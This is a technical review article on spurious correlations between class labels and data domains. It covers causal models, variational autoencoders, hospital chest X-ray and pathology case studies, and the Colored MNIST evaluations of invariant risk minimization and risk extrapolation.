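# Spurious correlations between class labels and domain labels, and the causal and variational methods meant to break them

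## Domains, labels and the causal vocabulary

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph or a diagnosis to an X-ray. Engineers fit it to examples whose labels they know. When the examples come from several sources, and some labels are more common in one source than in another, the classifier may learn to recognise the source instead of the animal or the disease, as can happen with X-rays from several hospitals. Researchers call such a correlation between label and source spurious, meaning that they do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. A prediction rule that depends on a spurious correlation is called a shortcut, and it fails when the correlation changes. Many proposed remedies borrow their language from the theory of cause and effect, and a good number use a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder.

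### Training on several domains

A domain (sometimes called an "environment") is the source of a batch of data or the condition under which it arose, such as one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) represents each training example as a triple (x, y, d) of an input, a label and a domain number. The training domains are numbered 1 to N, and the test examples all come from a further domain, N + 1. Domain generalization is the attempt to predict well on that unseen domain.

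The default way to train leaves d out altogether. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the examples from all domains and picks the classifier f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y),

where the sum runs over the n training examples and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that common practice goes a step further and shuffles the data. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark based on it, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. Shuffling brings the two sets closer together. It also destroys the record of what varies from source to source, and without that record one can hardly tell a stable pattern from an accidental one.

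Their illustration is a thought experiment in which most of the cows in the training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The fitted network reaches a low training error by labelling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found something similar with real photographs in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where they ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

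The same authors then measured the effect with camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and passing animals trigger, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. They had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a network on pictures from ten of them. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals in further pictures from those ten locations and 41.04% at new locations. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. The background is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. A new location also brings unfamiliar lighting and camera angles, which can make a classifier less accurate even if no correlation has changed. The photographs are still used as a test, for instance in *WildIng* (2026).

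Deliberately adding correlations to the data gives cleaner evidence. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), the experimenters built five spurious correlations into the training data of audio classifiers and found that four became shortcuts. This suggests that a correlation in the data makes a shortcut likely but does not guarantee one.

### Two correlations under one name

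Papers on this subject often run together two situations that can occur separately.

A label–domain correlation exists when class frequencies differ between domains, so that p(y|d=i) ≠ p(y|d=j) for some pair of domains i and j. Knowing the domain then helps predict the class. Ilse and colleagues study this situation.

A label–attribute correlation exists when a feature a of the input is irrelevant to the class but correlated with it in the training data, to a degree that may differ elsewhere. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition, in which the test data may differ from the training data only in p(a|y), the frequency of the attribute within each class. The class frequencies p(y) and the distribution of inputs given class and attribute, p(x|y,a), stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are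 portraits, the label is hair colour and the attribute is sex. If most of the men in the training data have dark hair, the model may misclassify a blond man.

Either situation can occur without the other. Suppose 90% of the photographs from one country show cows, compared with 10% from another, and every animal stands before the same grey wall and is photographed with the same model of camera. Class and domain are strongly correlated, but the picture contains no trace of the country apart from the animal, so the classifier has no spurious cue to exploit. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two domains in which 80% and 90% of the cows stand in pastures. Suppose also that the domains are the same size, that each has as many camels as cows, and that the camels stand in deserts at the same two rates. Knowing the domain then doesn't help to identify the animal, but a rule based on the landscape alone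 is right for 85% of the pooled photographs. In a third domain where both rates drop to 10%, the same rule is right 10% of the time.

The two situations overlap when a domain visibly affects its inputs. Scanner marks, colours and backgrounds that come from the domain are domain attributes. If class frequencies differ between domains, these attributes also predict the class.

The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A classifier forced to behave identically in every domain must make errors when class frequencies differ between domains. If it has to answer "cow" for the same share q of pictures in the country with 90% cows and the one with 10%, its error is at least |0.9 − q| in the first and |q − 0.1| in the second, so the average is at least 40%. Ilse and colleagues, extending a result of Zhao and colleagues, prove a general bound showing that the further apart the domains' class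 frequencies are, the larger the combined error that perfectly domain-independent features must produce. Yi and colleagues propose the weaker and safer requirement that the classifier's output be independent of the attribute given the label, so that it does not vary with the landscape among cows or among camels. They show that the expected loss of such a classifier is the same for every test distribution that their definition allows.

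An attribute can become more or less common without any change in how often each label occurs with it, and this kind of shift is distinct from spurious correlation. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) separates the two by writing the class frequency as p(y) = Σ_a p(y|a) p(a). Spurious correlation concerns p(y|a). If pastures become rarer and nothing else changes, only p(a) changes. In practice both can change at once, so Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, let the joint distribution of label and attribute vary between domains.

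### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A table of frequencies does not reveal why cows and pastures go together, and the reason decides what happens when circumstances change. A structural causal model (SCM) is a way of writing the reason down. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, define it as a list of assignments, one for each variable,

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, εᵢ),

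where paᵢ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of xᵢ, and εᵢ for independent noise, that is, all the influences the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the list into a graph, which must not contain loops. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into a product with one factor p(xᵢ|paᵢ) per variable.

Three small patterns make up every such graph. In a chain, such as country → landscape → background colour, the country affects the colour only through the landscape, so someone who knows the landscape learns nothing more about the colour from the country. A confounder is a common cause. In landscape ← country → animal, the landscape and the animal are correlated although neither affects the other, and the correlation disappears within any one country. A collider is a common effect, such as the place in the archive in animal → place in the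 archive ← landscape. The two causes may be independent in the world but become correlated in the data because of selection. If all four combinations of animal and landscape are equally common, but the editors of an archive throw out half of the untypical pictures (cows in deserts and camels in pastures), then two thirds of the remaining pasture pictures show a cow.

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside. In the model, this replaces the variable's assignment with the chosen value, deletes the arrows pointing into it, and leaves all other assignments unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(·) for this operation. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate it with an espresso machine. The barometer reading x is good evidence about the boiler pressure y, so p(y|x) depends on x. Breaking the barometer and forcing it to read zero does not change the pressure,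 so p(y|do(x)) = p(y).

The same operation gives the formula that causal methods for images use most. Take a country c, a landscape d and an animal y, with arrows from c to both of the others, and leave open for the moment whether d also affects y. The joint probability is p(c) p(d|c) p(y|d,c). Setting d by hand removes the factor p(d|c), and summing over the countries yields the back-door adjustment formula:

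P(y|do(d)) = Σ_c P(y|d,c) P(c).

The name refers to the path d ← c → y, which enters d through an arrow that points into it. Ordinary conditioning leads to an expression that looks almost the same,

P(y|d) = Σ_c P(y|d,c) P(c|d),

and *Casual Inference via Style Bias Deconfounding for Domain Generalization* (2025) uses it, with image style in the role of c, to describe what a conventional model learns. Only the weights are different. Conditioning weights each country by how probable it is given the landscape in the picture, while the intervention weights it by how common it is overall. To compute the back-door sum one needs a record of c. Where nobody has kept one, some authors turn to the front-door formula, as in *Bridge* (2026), which relies on an observed intermediate variable instead.

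An example shows how much the two expressions can differ. Suppose an archive holds 100 photographs from each of two countries. In the first country, 90% of the photographs show pasture rather than desert and, independently, 90% show cows rather than camels. In the second, both shares are 10%.

| | Cow, pasture | Cow, desert | Camel, pasture | Camel, desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
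| Second country | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Whole archive | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Of the 100 pasture photographs in the archive, 82 show a cow, so P(cow|pasture) = 0.82. The conditioning formula gives the same result, since a pasture photograph comes from the first country with probability 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the intervention, each country has a weight of one half, which gives P(cow|do(pasture)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. We would get the same figure if we laid turf under every animal in both countries and photographed them again, because the turf would not change which animals are cows. Within either country, the landscape doesn't help predict the animal. In the first country, for example, 90% of the animals are cows, whether they stand on grass or sand.

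In their version of the cow example, Ilse and colleagues treat the landscape as the domain d and the country as a hidden confounder. A collector who grouped the photographs by country would instead treat the country as the domain and the landscape as a domain attribute. The frequencies are the same either way, but only the collector who groups by country can compute the back-door sum.

### Why ordinary training picks up the landscape

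ERM works on the bottom row of the table. In a photograph of an animal half hidden behind a bush, the outline alone might favour a camel over a cow by 3 to 1, given that the two are equally common in the archive. But the animal stands in a pasture, which is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, times as likely with a cow as with a camel. Together the two clues favour the cow by about 1.5 to 1, so about 60% of such photographs in the archive show cows, and the classifier with the fewest errors on the archive has to answer "cow". Kaddour and colleagues call this reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", because a model that ignored usable information would be wasteful unless something in the training discouraged its use.

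In a third country, 90% of the animals are cows but only 10% of the pictures show pasture. A rule based only on landscape, which was right for 82% of the archive, is right for 18% of the pictures there. Collecting more photographs from the first two countries would not help. Yi and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited training data, a classifier that minimises the expected loss on the training distribution can be nearly perfect on that distribution and still fail once the correlation changes. In the extreme case, landscape and animal always agree in the training set. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour then have exactly the same training loss, so ERM does not favour the shape rule.

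### Variational autoencoders

The example treated "animal" and "landscape" as separate variables, but a photograph consists of pixels, so a method that treats the two differently must first infer them from the pixels. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced a common tool for this, the variational autoencoder (VAE). The model assumes that each input x is generated in two steps. First, a short list of hidden numbers z is drawn from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a Gaussian. Then x is drawn from a distribution p(x|z), which is computed by a neural network called the decoder. Fitting the decoder by maximum likelihood would require log p(x), and therefore an average of p(x|z) over all values of z, which is intractable for a network of any size. A second network, the encoder, therefore computes q(z|x), an approximation to the distribution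 of z given x.

The two networks are related by an identity, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) derives in a few lines from Bayes' rule:

log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise.

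The term E[log p(x|z)] rewards reconstruction. It measures how probable the input x is under the decoder's output after x is encoded as z and decoded. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance, this term penalizes squared pixel error.

The term KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) penalizes departures from the prior. If the encoder describes a hidden number by a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, in which case that number contains no information about x. Encoding information about x therefore increases the penalty, and training tends to keep information that improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty.

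The last term, KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), is the distance between the encoder's answer and the true distribution of z given x. Nobody can compute it, but it cannot be negative, and leaving it out gives the evidence lower bound:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ log p(x).

Training maximises this quantity, averaged over the data. The omitted term is the gap in the bound, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the size of this gap the tightness of the bound. Kingma and Welling also found that they could optimise the bound with ordinary gradient methods by writing a random draw as z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard Gaussian. The randomness then no longer depends on the encoder's parameters.

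The ELBO contains neither y nor d, so maximizing it does not require the encoder to store the animal in one place and the landscape in another. Hidden variables are identifiable if any two versions of the model that fit the data perfectly must agree on them, up to a harmless change such as reordering or rescaling. The hidden variables of a plain VAE with a Gaussian prior are not identifiable. Suppose z has two coordinates, one for shape and one for landscape, and we rotate the pair by 45 degrees. A standard Gaussian in two dimensions is round, so the prior is unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. Both versions fit any amount of data equally well, but each coordinate in the rotated version mixes shape and landscape. Which changes count as harmless depends on the purpose. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025), for instance,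 allows a hidden feature to be replaced by a transformed version as long as the probability of the label given the feature stays the same.

### Which way the arrow points

Authors disagree about where to put the label in the causal graph. Ilse and colleagues draw it as a cause of the input. In their graph, the class produces features such as shape and texture, the domain produces features such as colour and orientation, and together these features produce the image. They call predicting y from x anti-causal because it runs against the arrows. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also has an arrow from label to input. Kaddour and colleagues instead draw the label as an effect. In the graph they take as general, hidden "content" variables produce both the image and the label, hidden "style" variables help to produce only the image, and an unobserved confounder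 links content with style. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) likewise includes an unobserved core feature as a cause of the label.

The arrow between the label and the hidden feature can reasonably be drawn in either direction. An animal's species determines its shape, which makes the label a cause. But the label in a dataset is usually a word that somebody wrote down after looking at the picture, which makes it an effect of what the picture shows. In both cases, a mechanism that stays the same in every domain ties the hidden feature to the label, and the term "causal factor" can cover that feature whichever way the arrow points. A non-causal factor is a hidden feature that shapes the input but is related to the label only through a spurious correlation.

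The causal direction determines which probability stays constant across domains. An outline can be so blurred that cows and camels produce it equally often. If the label causes the shape, p(shape|y) is the same everywhere, but the best prediction changes with the class frequencies: the blurred animal is a cow with probability 0.9 in the first country of the example and 0.1 in the second. If the shape causes the label, p(y|shape) is constant, and the outline should receive the same prediction in both countries. Some methods search for one prediction rule that is valid in all domains. Such a rule exists if the shape causes the label, but may not exist if the label causes the shape and the class frequencies differ. Kaddour and colleagues describe a training method by Veitch and colleagues that applies a different penalty for each direction, so the user has to declare the direction beforehand.

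## Chest X-rays from three hospitals

The example of cows and camels in two countries has a close counterpart in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The images came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

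| Site | Images | Patients | Images with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0% |

The pneumonia label is strongly correlated with the domain, which here is the hospital. About 10% of the images from the two larger sites combined show pneumonia, but the rate is 34% at Mount Sinai, one of the two.

A classifier can use the correlation only if the hospital can be identified from the image, so Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify it. The network was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which often looks different from site to site. But the network could also identify the hospital from other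 parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. That count may exaggerate how widely the clues are spread, since each region in the network's last layer also receives information from surrounding parts of the image. Still, cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital. Zech and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress their images also help identify the source.

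### Accuracy inside and outside the training hospitals

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
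|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Pooling the data hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick from healthy patients of the same hospital. Within Mount Sinai, the pooled network scored 0.805, against 0.802 for the network trained there alone, and within NIH it did slightly worse than the NIH network. The higher overall score of 0.931 came from comparing images from different hospitals, where the hospital alone is usually enough to put them in the right order.

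After outside reviewers had read the analysis, Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. They ranked the test images from Mount Sinai and NIH only by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence and obtained an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is so high because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia and only 20% of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore correctly orders 73% of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without, and leaves 25% tied. Counting a tie as half gives about 0.86.

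The pooled network scored 0.931 in the test on its training hospitals but only 0.815 at Indiana, so the first test greatly overestimated how well it would do there. These figures don't show that pooling made predictions at Indiana worse, because both single-hospital networks scored lower there. The Indiana estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia.

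In another experiment, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two larger sites. They kept the overall prevalence at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the sites. The third column below can be calculated from the prevalences alone.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
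|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks scored higher at the training hospitals and lower at Indiana. When prevalence was equal, the two scores were nearly the same. The confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana scores overlap, so the decline at Indiana is less certain than the widening gap between the last two columns.

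### The arrow from hospital to label

In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the hospital to the marks its equipment leaves, and another from the marks to the image. The disease also has an arrow to the image, through shadows on the lungs. The classifier exploits the last arrow, from the hospital to the label, by inferring the hospital from the marks and the likely label from the hospital. The hospital therefore confounds marks and label, as the country confounded landscape and animal. Adding a Mount Sinai token to an Indiana X-ray would not change whether the patient has pneumonia. If prevalence is equal at the two training sites, hospital and label are independent in the training data, so the marks do not help predict the label.

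The arrow from hospital to label represents several differences between the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, but a language-processing program labelled the Mount Sinai images. The program counted an image as positive even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

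The hospital may also be too coarse a domain. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 portable scans in a test set as coming from either the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A back-door sum over hospitals would miss this confounder because it varies within a single hospital.

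Comparisons between hospitals cannot establish why accuracy falls. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images scored 0.802 there but 0.717 at NIH. Because it saw only one hospital in training, it could not have learned a shortcut from the difference in prevalence between hospitals. It may have relied on differences between departments. But the NIH patients were also 16 years younger on average, and a different program had labelled their images. Zech and colleagues name the lack of detail about the patients as their main limitation.

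A classifier that is accurate at a new hospital may still be relying on a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) lists the drain as a typical shortcut in its review of earlier work. A classifier that relies on the drain could score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

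### Injecting correlations of known strength

Researchers can get around the difficulty by adding a spurious correlation of known strength. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, using the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States, grouped by region. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. They compared ERM with seven domain generalization methods, including some that penalise differences in error between domains and one that aligns the hidden features of different domains.

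In the simplest test, the models received an extra feature, a copy of the correct answer that was reversed for some patients. In the harshest setting, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the test region. ERM had an AUC of 0.879 without the extra feature and 0.305 with it, far worse than guessing. The best of the other seven methods reached 0.400. When the copy was wrong for 20%, 30% and 40% of the training patients, ERM scored 0.694 and the best alternative scored 0.726. These comparisons slightly overstate the alternatives' performance, because the best of the seven was chosen after the test.

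The choice of validation data mattered more than the choice of method. For the figures above, Zhang and colleagues selected models by their accuracy in the training regions. When they instead selected models on a separate group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time, ERM rose from 0.305 to 0.678 in the harshest setting, and the best alternative reached 0.733. A hospital can select models this way only if it has labelled data in which the correlation is weaker.

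Differences between the training regions also helped. In another test, the experimenters added noise to each patient's recorded weight so that weight correlated with survival in one direction during training and in the opposite direction at test time. Varying the strength of this correlation more between the training regions raised ERM from 0.388 to 0.556 and the best alternative from 0.440 to 0.655. A rule based on an unstable feature has a higher training error when the feature's correlation with survival varies more, which makes the instability easier to detect.

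Zhang and colleagues used four public X-ray collections with their natural differences and did not inject these two correlations, which they considered clinically meaningless in X-rays. They tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States. For pneumonia, ERM trained on the American collections scored 0.718 on PadChest. The best alternative scored 0.756 and two others scored 0.639 and 0.600, while ordinary training on PadChest's own images gave 0.841. The natural imbalance is much milder than in the study by Zech and colleagues, with pneumonia in 1.3% to 7.4% of the images.

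They then made the X-ray task harder by discarding images until pneumonia was ten times as common among men as among women in one training collection, three times as common in another, and equally common in both sexes in PadChest. ERM fell to 0.640, and the best alternative reached 0.653. They advise that a hospital with its own data will almost always do better to train on them, even though the model will pick up any spurious correlations in those data.

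### Foundation models and the medical centre

Chest X-rays still carry marks of their source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identifies almost perfectly which of four public collections an X-ray came from. But the network was trained for that task, so the result does not show whether a model trained for general use retains the same information.

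The evidence is more direct in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. Researchers there now mostly use foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled tissue images. Such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a hospital or company then trains a small classifier on the embeddings. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and training without labels rewards a model for capturing any recurring pattern, including these differences. The embedding can therefore encode which medical centre an image came from before anyone has chosen a diagnosis to predict.

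De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models on about 2,000 small patches of tissue from five organs and five centres. A simple classifier using the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with an accuracy of 0.993 and the organ with an accuracy of 0.83. They also took each patch's 50 nearest neighbours among the embeddings and divided the number from the same organ by the number from the same centre. This ratio exceeded 1 only for Virchow2, at 1.2.

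To see whether this affects predictions, they examined the patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the share among the closest neighbours was over 95%. The errors were thus quite closely linked to the centre, though the task was naming an organ, which is easier and less consequential than diagnosing a tumour. In a 2026 news release, BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, described a case closer to clinical use, in which a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

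A model's embeddings can encode the centre an image came from and still be organised more by biology than by centre. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 models on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres in which some patches contain spread from breast cancer. The centre could be predicted from the embeddings with an accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00, and the presence of tumour with an accuracy between 0.93 and 0.99. For each patch, they then compared the distance to the nearest patches with the same tumour status from other centres with the distance to the nearest patches with the opposite status from the same centre. In 13 of the 20 models, the typical patch was closer to those with the same tumour status. The share of patches that were not was 12.9% in Virchow2, the best model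 by this measure, and 99.3% in Hibou-L, the worst. Models that did better on this comparison also lost less accuracy when the researchers introduced a shortcut into the training of a classifier.

A large archive doesn't necessarily help to separate centre from disease. The Cancer Genome Atlas holds tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each site code belongs to one combination of institution and cancer type, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). The code therefore predicts the cancer type perfectly. Separating the two requires the same tissue under different conditions. The PLISM collection provides this, with sections from 46 types of human tissue under 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Scanning one slide on two machines is a real intervention on the scanner, because the disease stays the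 same. The same paper cites a study of this design in which changing the scanner left the ranking of patients largely intact but shifted the predicted probabilities. A patient near a treatment threshold could therefore get a different result from a different machine.

Matched images can also serve as training data. SPECTRA, the method in that paper, adjusts a foundation model so that patches from the same spot have similar embeddings whatever the scanner or stain, and patches from different spots do not. This goes further than colour augmentation, an older practice that randomly alters the colours of training images. A newer robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1, measures the effect. It counts only neighbours of the same class from another centre and neighbours of another class from the same centre, and gives the first group's share of the total. SPECTRA raised the index for all seven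 models tested, for instance from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average gain for ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87, but the preprint did not disclose the training procedure, so other groups could not reproduce it.

SPECTRA changed diagnostic accuracy much less than it changed the index. On the three datasets used to compute the index, the average accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by between −0.005 and +0.003. Those datasets balance classes across centres, so a classifier gains little from recognising the centre, which may explain why weakening the trace had so little effect. On a separate set of 38 slide-classification tasks, the average AUC rose for every model.

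## Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues created Colored MNIST by adding a shortcut to a set of handwritten digits, two years before Zhang and colleagues gave their hospital models a copy of the label. The dataset is simple enough that one can work out on paper what the best classifier does. Arjovsky and colleagues used it to test invariant risk minimization (IRM), which they proposed as an alternative to ERM.

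### Shape, label and colour

Arjovsky and colleagues made MNIST a two-class task by giving images of the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and images of 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1. They flipped each label with probability 0.25 to get the label y that the classifier must predict. They then coloured the digit red if y = 1 and green if y = 0, but swapped the two colours with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.

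The causal graph is a chain, shape → label → colour, with another arrow from the domain to the colour. Changing a digit's colour does not change its label.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

If the training domains are equally large, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled images and shape for 75%. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the pooled images, and the reverse holds in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%, so colour is right in about 65% of the cases where the two disagree. The best classifier on the pooled images therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses only colour, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test domain.

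The label noise makes colour the stronger cue. Without it, shape would always predict the label correctly, and ERM could reach zero error by ignoring colour. This reliance on noise limits what the dataset can show about ordinary photographs, which people label by looking at them. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ERM to do well when such labels contain almost no errors.

Unlike the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH, Colored MNIST has no label–domain correlation, because the class frequencies are the same in all three domains. The label is correlated with an attribute, colour, and only p(colour|y) changes between domains, as in the definition by Yi and colleagues.

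### One classifier for every domain

A red digit belongs to class 1 with probability 0.8 in the first training domain and 0.9 in the second. An image of a 7 belongs to class 1 with probability 0.75 in both. A single classifier that uses only shape can therefore be optimal in both domains, while one that uses colour would have to predict different probabilities in each.

An older method, invariant causal prediction, applies this idea to tables with named variables. It tests which subsets of the variables predict the outcome in the same way in every domain, and returns the variables that all the accepted subsets share. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) notes that these are direct causes of the outcome, up to a controlled rate of error. Single pixels are not meaningful causes of anything, so Arjovsky and colleagues divided the classifier into two parts instead. A function Φ computes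 features from the image, and a second function w turns the features into a prediction. IRM is the problem

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every training domain e,

where R_e is the average loss in domain e. For the usual losses, the condition means that the average label for a given value of Φ(x) is the same in every domain where that value occurs.

The condition contains a separate minimisation for each domain, which makes the problem hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in two steps. Doubling Φ and halving a linear w leaves the prediction unchanged, so they fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ be the whole classifier. They then replaced the condition with a penalty on the slope of each domain's loss at w = 1:

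Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

This practical version is called IRMv1, and λ sets the weight of its penalty. The penalty is positive if scaling all the classifier's outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in some domain, which means the classifier is too cautious or too confident there.

In Colored MNIST, for example, suppose Φ gives the log-odds of class 1 and the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. A colour-only classifier fitted to the pooled data gives odds of 85 to 15, which is overconfident in the first domain and too cautious in the second. Its slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − p), where p is the share of images for which colour is right, so it equals +0.087 in the first domain and −0.087 in the second. A shape-only classifier with odds of 3 to 1 has a slope of zero in both domains. Its average loss is higher,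 at 0.562 against 0.423, but once λ exceeds about 19, the colour-only classifier has the higher total of loss and penalty.

### Equal losses, and the published scores

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compared the losses directly. The colour-only classifier just described has a loss of 0.51 in the first domain and 0.34 in the second, while the shape-only classifier has 0.56 in both. Their V-REx method penalises the variance of the domain losses:

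Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m).

A second version, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted sum of the domain losses. The weights add up to 1 but can be negative, down to a fixed limit, which lets the method extrapolate the difference between the training domains. For example, weights of 2 and −1 give the loss in a hypothetical domain where colour matches the label only 70% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
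|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Negative weights were essential. When Krueger and colleagues allowed only positive weights, which amounts to minimising the loss in the worst training domain, test accuracy was 22.3%. ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% achievable from shape and colour, which suggests that the network memorised some of the flipped labels.

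The reported scores of IRM and REx relied on settings chosen using the test domain. As Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across all three domains, including the test domain, was highest. A user with no labelled images from the new domain could not choose settings this way. Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily, and Krueger and colleagues later reused the IRM settings for both versions of REx. With settings chosen on the training domains alone, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% in a version of the task that averages accuracy across different choices of held-out domain.

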